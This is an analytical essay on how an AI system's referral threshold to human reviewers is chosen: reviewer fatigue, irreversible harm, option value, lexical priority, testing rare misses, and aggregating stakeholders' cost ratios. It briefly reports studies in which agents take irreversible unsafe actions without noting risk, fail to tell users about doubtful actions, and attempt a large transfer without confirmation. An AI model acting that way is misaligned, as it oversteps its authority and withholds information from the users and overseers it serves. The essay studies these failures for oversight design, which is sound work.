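The fatigue simulation also counts only the danger that gets through. Adding a penalty for unneeded referrals could only lower the best referral rate. In a separate calculation, Turan assumed perfect reviewers and set the penalty for running an action that should have been blocked at 50 times the penalty for an unneeded referral. The policy with the lowest total penalty referred almost everything. The two calculations lead to nearly opposite policies for the same actions, which shows how much the best referral rate depends on the reviewer.

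Turan also had language models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer, to test how far reviewers would agree about what is risky. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas, but some of the "danger" in the table is open to dispute.

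### Changing the review process instead

Fatigue is a reason to refer less only if the review process can't change. Suppose the organization behind Policy B hires enough reviewers that each handles 100 cases and still catches 95% of those that need a person. Policy B then lets only 4.4 harms through. At R = 50, its total harm falls from 1,412 to 572, about half of Policy A's 1,145. Policy B still does better than Policy A if recruiting and training the extra reviewers adds less than 573 units to its total.

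It could also batch referrals. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted one alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that request approval once for a whole plan instead of for each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which may mean that people read plans more carefully. But a user can also reject a plan because they want something else, and an agent may not stick to the plan they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers wrongly assumed that the agent would do what its plan said.

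Clearer requests might also help. Permission prompts often show a command without its effects, and approving a short, routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links such prompts to 31 of its 290 reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest removing repeats first, since about a quarter of the reminders they studied were repeats.

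Well-targeted alerts can keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about painkillers that a patient's genes may make riskier. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 96% when the patient had not taken such a drug before and 40% when the patient had. Clinicians may therefore have overridden many of the alerts because they judged that the patient already tolerated the drug.

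An automated check could also take over some of the reviewing. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and its performance did not decline over a session. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so adding them as a second check would have achieved little. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the automated check would have blocked.

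Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, but their position paper doesn't test these measures. They also argue that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills that oversight requires. If so, reviewers who are referred very few cases get little practice, and the catch rate could be low at both very low and very high referral volumes.

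An organization can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting cases with known answers among the real referrals, at randomly chosen times and referral volumes. Repeating the test with shorter shifts or better summaries would show whether these changes restore attention and how many harms get through with each. If the catch rate still falls steeply as volume rises, the organization should raise its referral threshold.

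## Can irreversible harm be given a finite weight?

When reviewers tire, an organization may do better to refer fewer cases and accept a few more missed referrals. That is easier to accept if someone can correct the resulting mistakes. If an agent moves a meeting to the wrong day, the user can move it back, but if it deletes the only copy of a database, nobody can restore it.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, and that the idea remains poorly defined. Economists have a definition that suits referrals, in which an irreversible act takes away the chance to use information that arrives later.

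### What acting now gives up

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea that the chance to learn more before making an irreversible decision has a value. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

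Suppose an agent is clearing a company's storage and finds an old archive. Deleting it saves $10 this month and $90 later. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for the archive at the end of the month, in which case not having it costs $400.

| Choice | No request (90%) | Request (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now, permanently | $100 | −$300 | $60 |
| Keep for good | $0 | $0 | $0 |
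| Keep for a month, then decide | $90 | $0 | $81 |
| Delete now, with a backup that costs $20 to restore | $100 | −$10 | $89 |

An agent that considers only deleting the archive or keeping it permanently will delete it. But waiting a month is better than either, because by then the agent will know whether the auditor wants the archive.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the average result of choosing with the later information, minus the best average result without it. If the agent waited a month and learned nothing, it would delete the archive anyway and average $50. The option value is therefore $81 − $50, or $31. The delay costs $10, so waiting is $21 better than deleting now. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the $21. These figures are plain averages, so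 the argument doesn't depend on risk aversion.

The option to wait changes the cost ratio R. If the only alternative to deleting the archive is to keep it permanently, keeping it unnecessarily costs $100 and deleting it wrongly costs $300, so R is 3 and the referral threshold is 25%. If a referral postpones the decision by a month, an unneeded one costs only $10, so R is 30 and the threshold is 3.2%. With the backup, a missed referral also costs only $10, so R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. At a 10% risk, the agent should therefore refer the permanent deletion but go ahead with the restorable one.

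Waiting has no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If the reviewer knows no more than the AI and can't find out more, a referral only takes up time, even when the act is irreversible. Option value can also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. An organization should probably estimate the direct harm of a mistake first.

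### Making more acts reversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those that someone can compensate for at a cost, and those with permanent effects. Once an agent has acted, a better model can't make the action easier to undo. The paper recommends changing the tools instead, for example by making actions reversible by default or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) also supports leaving irreversible steps until late, because an early one limits every later correction.

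Agents often take no special care with irreversible actions. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 75% of agents' unsafe actions were irreversible, and the agents took 97% of the unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk.

A developer can require confirmation only for irreversible actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. This cut over-correction from 42% to 12%. Instructing the agent to cite such evidence first, without blocking any commands, cut it to 13%, so the block itself added little on this measure.

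Adding an undo function may not be enough to justify lowering R. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search displayed one matching reservation but reported that there were two. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 agents, those that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. A mistake is still permanent if nobody learns of it until the undo period has passed, so a developer should check that users learn of doubtful actions in time before lowering R.

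### When waiting does the permanent harm

Referring a case isn't always the reversible choice. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting early commits unrecoverable money, but waiting lets warming and its damage grow.

Suppose a security agent sees what looks like an intruder copying customer records. If it suspends the account and is wrong, an employee loses an hour's work, which counts as 1 unit of harm. If it waits an hour for an engineer and the intruder is real, the stolen records do 50 units of harm. R is then 1/50, and the agent should suspend the account unless it is more than 98% sure there is no intruder.

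A long queue of referrals makes waiting even more harmful. If the agent can freeze the account for ten minutes while it asks a human, it may avoid most of the harm from both mistakes.

### Giving the harm absolute priority

Some people would refuse to give certain harms, such as a death, a finite R. If R is infinite, acting has infinite expected harm whenever p, the probability that the case needs a person, is above zero. Referring has an expected harm of at most 1, so the AI would have to refer every case that carries any risk, which in practice means nearly every case.

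An infinite R also fails to distinguish large risks from tiny ones. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing among three medicines that cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% or one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If death counts as infinitely bad, all three have the same expected value. Policies A and B in the 1,000-case example would also tie, although A misses 20 referrals and B misses 2.

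Ranking policies by missed referrals first, and using unneeded ones only to break ties, avoids this problem. B then beats A, but always referring beats both, however many unneeded referrals it makes. (If reviewers get tired, even this ranking might favor fewer referrals.)

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute priorities cannot deal satisfactorily with risk. Almost every act might cause the prohibited harm and almost none is certain to, so a workable ban would need a risk limit somewhere in between. Such a limit leads to a paradox. If the limit is 1%, an agent may make either of two deletions that each carry an independent 0.6% risk, but not both, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. If the agent applied the limit to each deletion separately, it would almost certainly cause the harm at least once in 1,000 deletions. Huemer finds the same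 difficulty in criminal trials. A court that convicts on anything less than certainty will sometimes punish innocent people, so an absolute ban on doing so threatens to rule out criminal justice.

Smith proposes ignoring negligible risks, and judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. A developer would then need a way to measure abnormality, which may be no easier than choosing a ratio.

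Absolute rules are more workable when they apply to types of action. Huemer concedes that zero tolerance might be plausible if a rule concerns a feature that many actions have no chance of having. An agent can tell whether a command would erase the main database far more reliably than whether it might eventually contribute to a death. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes such rules, called hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviors. Anthropic says they can make behavior more predictable and easier to test, but warns that models can apply them badly in unforeseen situations.

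A large finite ratio can make an AI almost as cautious as an infinite one would. At R = 1,000, always referring is the best of the four policies in the 1,000-case example, with a total harm of 950 compared with 2,352 for Policy B. But an AI with this ratio could still act without referring when the risk was below 0.1%.

### Capping missed referrals

An organization can also cap missed referrals and choose the policy that makes the fewest unneeded referrals within that cap. People who can't agree whether a missed referral is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as an unneeded one may still agree on how many missed referrals are tolerable. A regulator can enforce a cap without knowing a company's costs. A cap on the total risk over a year avoids Huemer's paradox, since a second deletion is acceptable only if its risk fits within what remains of the cap after the first.

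The usual reply is that a cap on missed referrals implies a finite weight, just as a target error rate does. With a cap of 2 missed referrals per 1,000 cases, the organization would choose Policy B, which makes sense only if R is between 15.7 and 299. With a cap of 20, it would choose Policy A, which implies that R is between 2.3 and 15.7.

Caps can still be useful, and this gives an organization a way to check them. Catching one more case than Policy B means 299 more unneeded referrals, or about 50 hours of review at ten minutes each. A hospital that set the cap at 2 would be choosing not to spend those 50 hours to prevent one more missed referral. That may be reasonable if a miss results in a misfiled form, but hardly if it results in a patient's death. A cap also treats all misses alike, so the hospital would need separate caps for the two kinds of miss.

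### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

An AI that learns by trial and error can't safely discover which acts are catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The learner tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of each action's probability of avoiding it. It sees the mentor's advice but never these probabilities.

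Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of cases becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose a million cases fall into 10,000 groups, and advice about one group says nothing about the others. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups. If half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all million cases is about 1 in 77,000.

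The second result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless, and that advice about one case applies to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, asks for help in unfamiliar cases, and occasionally asks at random. As the number of cases grows, the share it asks about and its added chance of catastrophe relative to the mentor both fall to zero.

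The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful, though. If n numbers describe each case and T is the number of cases, the upper bound on the share of questions falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)). Reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times as many cases when n = 1, and 10^42 times as many when n = 10. A real system might learn much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

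In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to learners that must also do useful work, in settings where one action can permanently limit later options. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same position. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the learner only with the best behavior available from its current position. By that standard, a learner that makes an irreparable mistake on its first step can score perfectly afterward, because none of its remaining choices matter. A referral score that restarts the comparison after every error would have the same flaw.

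In both papers, the mentor's advice arrives before the learner acts, waiting for it does no harm, and the mentor never tires. The guarantees are therefore weakest in emergencies and when review teams are overloaded.

### How much data a high penalty requires

Jiang proved in November 2026 how the number of training examples needed grows with the penalty for an error. The learner trains on error-free examples and is given the form of the correct rule, but not its details. It may abstain for a penalty of 1. The table shows the approximate effect of raising R from 9 to 99, which raises the penalty for an error from 10 to 100, while keeping the learner's worst-case expected penalty the same.

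| Form of the rule | Example | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | Approve payments below some amount | About the same |
| Several conditions that must all hold | Approve if the sender, device and account all pass | About 5 times as many |
| A range for each of several measurements | Approve if the amount, time and distance are all in range | About 10 times as many |

With a single cutoff, the learner can abstain only on amounts between the largest known to be acceptable and the smallest known to be unacceptable. More examples shrink this gap, however harmful an error is. When the rule sets ranges on several measurements, far more cases remain unsettled, and the learner either abstains on many of them or risks very harmful errors.

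If errors are forbidden, which is equivalent to an infinite R, no finite number of examples is enough to learn a rule that sets ranges on two or more measurements. With any finite penalty, such rules can be learned. This is a practical argument for a finite weight, although Jiang's worst-case results don't show how many examples a language model would need.

### Measuring rare misses

A high R also makes testing harder. Policy B missed 2 of the 50 cases that needed a person, or 4%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is roughly 0.5% to 14%. At R = 100, its total harm per 1,000 cases was 552, but the true average could be about 377 to 1,038, even if the 352 unneeded referrals and the share of cases that need a person are exactly right. Always referring does 950 units of harm, which is within that range, so the test can't show whether Policy B is better. At R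 = 1,000, the range is about 600 to 7,200.

A test with no misses still leaves some doubt about the true miss rate. If an AI correctly refers all n cases that need a person, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. If only 5% of cases need a person, finding that many means labeling about 60,000 randomly sampled cases.

The number of cases required grows in proportion to R. Suppose an organization wants to be confident that missed referrals add no more than 50 units of harm per 1,000 cases. If 50 of every 1,000 cases need a person, the miss rate can be at most 1/R, so the AI has to handle about 3R cases that need a person without missing any. That is 300 cases at R = 100 and 30,000 at R = 10,000. If the AI misses two, the requirement roughly doubles.

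Enriched test sets, which contain extra cases that need a person, make this much less work. An evaluator can collect 3,000 such cases directly instead of searching through 60,000 ordinary ones. The evaluator then has to combine the results with a separate estimate of how common these cases are in real use, and still needs ordinary cases to count unneeded referrals. An enriched set also can't reveal misses of a kind its designers didn't think of. If 2% of the real cases that need a person are of such a kind, and the AI misses them all, its true miss rate is at least 2%, even if it caught all 3,000 test cases.

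Giving each severity class its own R prevents a hundred trivial misses from hiding one disaster. The four classes in *Revisable by Design* would be a reasonable start, but an evaluator would also have to consider how much harm each action does, since permanently deleting a blank file does none. Dividing the cases also leaves fewer in each class. If only 5 of the 50 cases involve permanent harm and the AI refers all 5, its miss rate for that class could still be as high as 45%.

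Evaluators can learn more from each test by counting what the AI tried to do, even when no harm followed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model that attempted a $5 million transfer without asking for confirmation and failed only because the account held too little money, a result the paper calls accidental safety. A score based on outcomes would record no harm, but the model had missed a referral, and the transfer would have gone through if the account had held enough money.

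## Who should set the cost ratio when stakeholders disagree?

A company that runs a referral system pays for unneeded referrals, and its reviewers spend time on them. When the AI misses a referral, most of the harm usually falls on someone else, such as a patient whose scan it misread or a customer whose records it deleted. R therefore often compares one person's harm with another's. If each group counted only its own losses, the reviewers would set R at zero and the people at risk would set it at infinity.

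The division isn't always that clear. A patient who has a needless colonoscopy bears part of the harm of an unneeded referral, and a hospital that misses a cancer may face a lawsuit. People also don't always put themselves first. In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 family doctors in England to rate the harms and benefits of urgent cancer referrals for patients, for the health service or society, and for themselves or their practice. Doctors who saw larger benefits for patients were more likely to refer the study's hypothetical patients, while their ratings for themselves or their practice made no detectable difference. The researchers concede that pressure from hospitals and health authorities may matter more in real practice.

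### Asking for a number

The simplest way to find out someone's R is to ask how many unneeded referrals they would accept to avoid one missed referral. Kostopoulou and colleagues asked the doctors in their study how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer would be acceptable for each cancer found. The median answer was 33 and the mean was 43, but 17% of the doctors answered 90 or more on a scale that ended at 100.

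These answers did not predict which doctors referred more patients. Ratings of how bad each mistake is, from 0 to 100, predicted it only weakly. If one doctor's gap between the two ratings was 50 points wider than another's, the model predicted a difference of just 0.2 on a five-point scale of willingness to refer. A stated ratio may therefore be a poor guide to the values people act on.

The question is also ambiguous. In the 1,000-case example, Policy B makes 7.3 unneeded referrals for each needed one, but 15.7 for each extra case it catches compared with Policy A. Someone who would accept 10 might approve or reject B, depending on which figure they have in mind. R corresponds to the second figure, so stakeholders should be asked how many unneeded referrals they would accept to avoid one more miss.

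An interviewer can ask for a risk threshold instead, but thresholds that look close can imply very different values of the cost ratio R. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests*, a study of hip and knee replacements, considered thresholds from 0.1% to 1%. A clinician who chose 0.1% would accept 999 unneeded tests for each needed one, while a clinician who chose 1% would accept only 99.

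### Inferring the ratio from choices

In a discrete-choice survey, people choose between options with different benefits and harms, and researchers infer from those choices how people weigh the benefits against the harms. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and health professionals to choose between two bowel scans. For every 5,000 people screened, the enhanced scan found one more cancer than the standard scan but sent more healthy people for a colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of these extra colonoscopies, up to 4,250, and recorded the highest number that each person would accept.

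| | 72 patients | 50 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Median false alarms accepted per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Median false alarms accepted per extra polyp found | 22 | 6 |
| Accepted every number offered for cancer | 38% | 6% |

The patients' median for cancer equals the highest number they could choose, so their true median may be higher. The polyp figures seem slightly too high because the calculation applies the false-alarm rate to everyone screened, including the quarter who have polyps. Correcting this gives about 16.5 and 4.5.

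Boone and colleagues told participants that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 of 500 people. At that rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would cause eight or nine perforations. Some participants may not have thought this through. The researchers showed further slides about the harms to 47 people who had accepted every proposed number of needless colonoscopies to find an extra cancer, and 16 changed their minds.

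Metric elicitation chooses each question based on the previous answers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, proposed showing someone the error counts of two classifiers and asking which they prefer. With the 1,000 cases, a person who prefers Policy A to never referring has an R above 2.3. If they also prefer B to A, their R is above 15.7. Each round of questions halves the remaining range of thresholds, so even a precise estimate takes few questions.

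Four years later, *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported the first user study, in which ten people compared systems for diagnosing cancer. The weights fitted to their choices imply ratios from 1.8 to 31, with six people between 6 and 7. These weights correctly predicted 73% to 100% of each person's choices in 15 further comparisons. In interviews afterward, everyone knew which mistake they considered worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse.

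The method was imprecise for cautious people. It stopped after narrowing the threshold to a range about 3 percentage points wide, so for the two people with an estimated R of 31, the true R could have been anywhere from about 20 to 63. Searching over the logarithm of R would avoid this.

Pairwise choices also reveal less about a group than about one person. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) points out that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a real split from noise. Suppose half of a group has an R of 1 and the other half an R of 50. The first half ranks never referring first, then policy A, then policy B, and the second half ranks them in the opposite order. Every pairwise vote is then a tie, as it would be if people answered at random. Asking each person to rank all three policies would reveal the split, because nobody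 would put A first.

### How much the answers vary

In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, participants accepted 205 extra false alarms for each life saved. The paper compares this with two studies of breast screening. The figure was about 48 in one study, and in the other, 63% of women considered 500 or more reasonable and 37% would accept 10,000.

Some of this variation arises because surveys differ in which harms they count as part of a miss. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) had 1,018 British adults choose between screening programs. The published weights imply that respondents considered a missed cancer about as bad as 10 false alarms, and a cancer death about as bad as 140. The figure for a missed cancer is low partly because the survey listed deaths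 separately. Anyone who takes a ratio from a survey should check which consequences the ratio covers.

The average also describes few of the respondents. About two-thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. Only about a quarter weighed the benefits against the harms.

Members of the same profession disagree too. In *Unmet needs in cellulitis diagnosis*, a set of interviews about tests for a skin infection, 14 of 25 health professionals cared more about catching every case and 9 cared more about avoiding false alarms.

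Some stakeholders object to an AI making the decision, whatever the value of R. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a survey of 802 Australians, 42% were strongly against using AI, and respondents strongly preferred that it not work alone or decide which scans to prioritize. People can't express this objection as a cost ratio, except by asking for one so high that the AI refers everything.

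### Three stakeholders and two winners

Suppose a manager sets R at 5, a doctor at 20 and a patient representative at 100, and they must choose between Policies A and B. Policy A misses 20 referrals and makes 70 unneeded ones, while Policy B misses 2 and makes 352. In the table, regret is the extra harm compared with the policy the person prefers.

| | Manager | Doctor | Patient representative | Average | Largest regret |
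|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unneeded referral = 1 | 170 | 470 | 2,070 | 903 | 1,518 |
| B, unneeded referral = 1 | 362 | 392 | 552 | 435 | 192 |
| A, weights add up to 1 | 28.3 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 15.0 |
| B, weights add up to 1 | 60.3 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 28.2 | 32.0 |

In the first two rows, everyone counts an unneeded referral as 1 unit of harm. B then has the lower average harm and the smaller maximum regret, and it wins a vote by two to one.

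The last two rows divide each person's costs by 1 + R, so that their weights for the two mistakes add up to 1. Nobody's preference changes and B still wins the vote, but A now has the lower average cost and the smaller maximum regret.

The result changes because a ratio doesn't measure the size of either harm. The patient representative may believe that a missed referral is terrible or that an unneeded one hardly matters. If all three stakeholders value an unneeded referral at $10, they value a missed one at $50, $200 and $1,000, and B has the lower total cost. If they all value a missed referral at $1,000 instead, the same ratios put an unneeded one at $200, $50 and $10. A then has the lower total cost, at $78,200 compared with $97,520 for B.

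The three stakeholders may not share a harm that can serve as the unit. Averaging their unscaled costs is equivalent to using a single cost ratio of 41.7, and averaging their rescaled costs is equivalent to using 12.4. The break-even ratio of 15.7 lies between these two values.

Decision analysts often make each person's weights add up to 1. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) does so for stakeholders with quite different views on cost, sustainability and security of supply, and Ali and colleagues did so for their ten participants. This is harmless when the weights only rank options for one person, but it becomes a judgment about how much each person counts once someone adds different people's results together.

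### Adding up harm across people

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave a famous argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with little mathematics. It has two main assumptions:

- Rankings of risky options, both for each person and overall, follow expected utility theory, which values an option at the average utility of its possible outcomes.
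- An option that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both receive a benefit or neither does. In a second gamble, it decides which one of them receives it. Each person has a 50% chance of the benefit in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and must be equally good overall. It follows that the overall value is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

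Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. Critics object that a person's weight can't be separated from the scale of that person's utility, as Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In the example, if the doctor's and the patient representative's units count equally, B has the lower total unless the manager's unit counts more than 8.3 times as much as each of theirs. If the weights are made to add up to 1, the manager's unit counts 3.5 times as much as the doctor's and 17 times as much as the patient representative's. Both choices are consistent with the theorem.

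Harsanyi thought that anyone who chooses rationally and impartially must act as if they had compared people's utilities, even when they lack the facts to do so objectively. He also argued that the weights given to those utilities can be more objective when more facts about the individuals are available. For referrals, the relevant facts include how much time reviewers lose and what happens to people whose cases the AI misses. Collecting these facts seems more useful than averaging three stakeholders' stated ratios, especially if they disagree because they believe different things about the harm.

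Asking how many unneeded referrals equal one missed referral assumes that harms to different people add up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make this point about a similar question in health economics, the person trade-off. Patients who accepted false alarms no matter how many there were may have been rejecting that assumption rather than misunderstanding the question.

### Giving everyone an equal say

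Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces the same problem, because each theory measures value in its own units. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare this to a vote among the theories. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed scaling the theories so that their best options all have the same value, and so do their worst. In the chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, MacAskill and his coauthors reject this proposal and argue for giving every theory the same variance, a measure of how far its values spread around their average.

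*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends variance scaling as a way to give each theory an equal say, and suggests the arguments also apply to people. But if people rescale their costs separately for each decision, which policy wins can depend on options nobody wants. The table shows which policy has the lowest total cost when each stakeholder's best option is set to 0 and worst to 1.

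| Policies under consideration | Winner |
|---|---|
| A and B | B |
| Never refer, A and B | A |
| Never refer, A, B and always refer | B |

All three stakeholders prefer A to never referring and B to always referring, yet adding these two policies changes the winner twice. Scaling by variance gives the same three winners. The paper also proves that any such method that rescales within a single decision can favor one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. It recommends rescaling across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by likelihood. Even that may not be enough, since Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance scaling and other methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite choices.

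Giving stakeholders an equal say may also be the wrong goal for referrals, because a reviewer who loses ten minutes would have as much influence as a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. When the stakes differ this much, comparing the harms directly, even if roughly, is probably better than using a formula that leaves out the comparison.

### A median or a bargain

The median ratio doesn't require a common unit. In the example it is 20, which favors B. With an odd number of people, the median always selects the same policy as a majority vote between two, because everyone with an R above the break-even ratio prefers the policy that misses fewer needed referrals. Using the median also discourages exaggeration. If the patient representative claimed a ratio of 10,000, the mean ratio would rise from 42 to 3,342, but the median would stay at 20.

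But the median depends on who takes part. With two managers and one patient representative, it would be 5. Boone and colleagues weighted patients and professionals equally when they combined the two groups. For cancer, the combined median was 2,250 false alarms, between the two groups' medians. For polyps, it was 6, the same as for the professionals alone.

Bargaining can take account of how much people care. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament whose delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with a third of the votes has a one-third chance of winning, so the minority has something to bargain with.

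Suppose the three stakeholders used this rule, and a third policy, C, referred 200 cases and caught 42 of the 50 that needed a person. Without a deal, A would have a one-third chance of being chosen and B a two-thirds chance, so on average there would be 8 missed referrals and 258 unneeded ones. C also misses 8 but makes only 158 unneeded referrals, so all three should accept it.

The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if it fails. If A stays in place until everyone agrees to a change, the manager has no reason to accept C, because the manager's ratio puts the total harm at 198 for C and 170 for A. Operators often control the existing system, while the people whose cases it will miss may not know that they are at risk.

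### Protecting the people at risk

A floor guarantees some protection before anyone votes or bargains. If the organization allows at most 10 missed referrals per 1,000 cases, it has to reject A but can still choose between B and C. The doctor, who has the median ratio, would choose C. The organization may also need a separate limit for each affected group, because the overall miss rate can be low even when the rate in a small group is high.

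A floor that is too strict can harm the people it is meant to protect. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* cites an estimate that trying to miss fewer than 2% of heart problems in patients with chest pain may do more harm than good, because further tests carry their own risks.

Separate ratios for different types of case can resolve some disputes. For example, a manager who proposes a ratio of 5 may be thinking of misfiled forms, while a patient representative who proposes 100 may be thinking of missed cancers. Boone and colleagues' participants accepted hundreds of times as many false alarms to find a cancer as to find a polyp. But separating the two didn't bring patients and professionals closer together. The patients' ratio was about 3.4 times the professionals' for cancer and 3.7 times for polyps.

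### Leaving the decision to an accountable body

The organization could let a public body set the ratio. NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, recommends urgent investigation or referral when symptoms indicate at least a 3% risk of cancer, which implies an R of about 32. Its previous guideline based its recommendations on a wide range of risks, few of them below 5%. A 5% threshold implies an R of 19. The group that wrote the new guideline wanted a lower threshold to improve diagnosis and chose 3% after considering the financial and clinical costs. It allowed lower thresholds for children and did not apply the 3% threshold to routine tests by family doctors.

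NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the 3% threshold as a pragmatic choice, made by consensus, that stakeholders found broadly reasonable. But Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* criticized the panel for not giving a cogent argument for 3%, and for dismissing concerns that age limits could delay diagnosis in younger people.

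NICE's authority doesn't make 32 the right ratio. The doctors in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study gave a similar median answer, 33, but this is weak evidence because many of them probably knew NICE's guidance. But NICE's approach lets critics know what the number is, who chose it and where to object. With an AI system, the ratio may exist only in a configuration file or as a side effect of a target error rate.

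Doctors can also depart from a threshold when they think it's wrong for a patient. In the same study, 69% of the doctors' responses clearly followed the 3% rule before they saw an algorithm's risk estimate, and 75% did afterward. An AI would apply the threshold to every case, so a badly chosen ratio could do more damage.

### What people can agree on without a ratio

People who disagree about R can still agree to reject any policy that has both more missed referrals and more unneeded referrals than another. For example, a policy with 22 missed referrals and 122 unneeded ones is worse than policy A whatever value of R they choose.

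They can also reject some policies that beat A on one count and B on the other. Suppose Policy D misses 14 referrals and makes 214 unneeded ones. Applying A to a random half of the cases and B to the rest would, on average, miss 11 referrals and make 211 unneeded ones. Both numbers are lower than D's, so D isn't the best choice at any cost ratio.

Testing several ratios can show whether a conclusion depends on R. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) compared measures for choosing rules that detect errors in data, using seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 10. Two of the measures failed to choose a lowest-cost rule at all seven ratios. Stakeholders who prefer very different ratios could therefore agree that these two measures are a poor way to find the lowest-cost rule.

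When two policies remain, the evaluator should report the break-even ratio, which is 15.7 here. The doctor and the patient representative both have ratios above that, so they can choose B without settling whether R is 20 or 100. They still disagree with the manager about whether avoiding one more missed referral is worth about 2.6 hours of needless review, at ten minutes per case.

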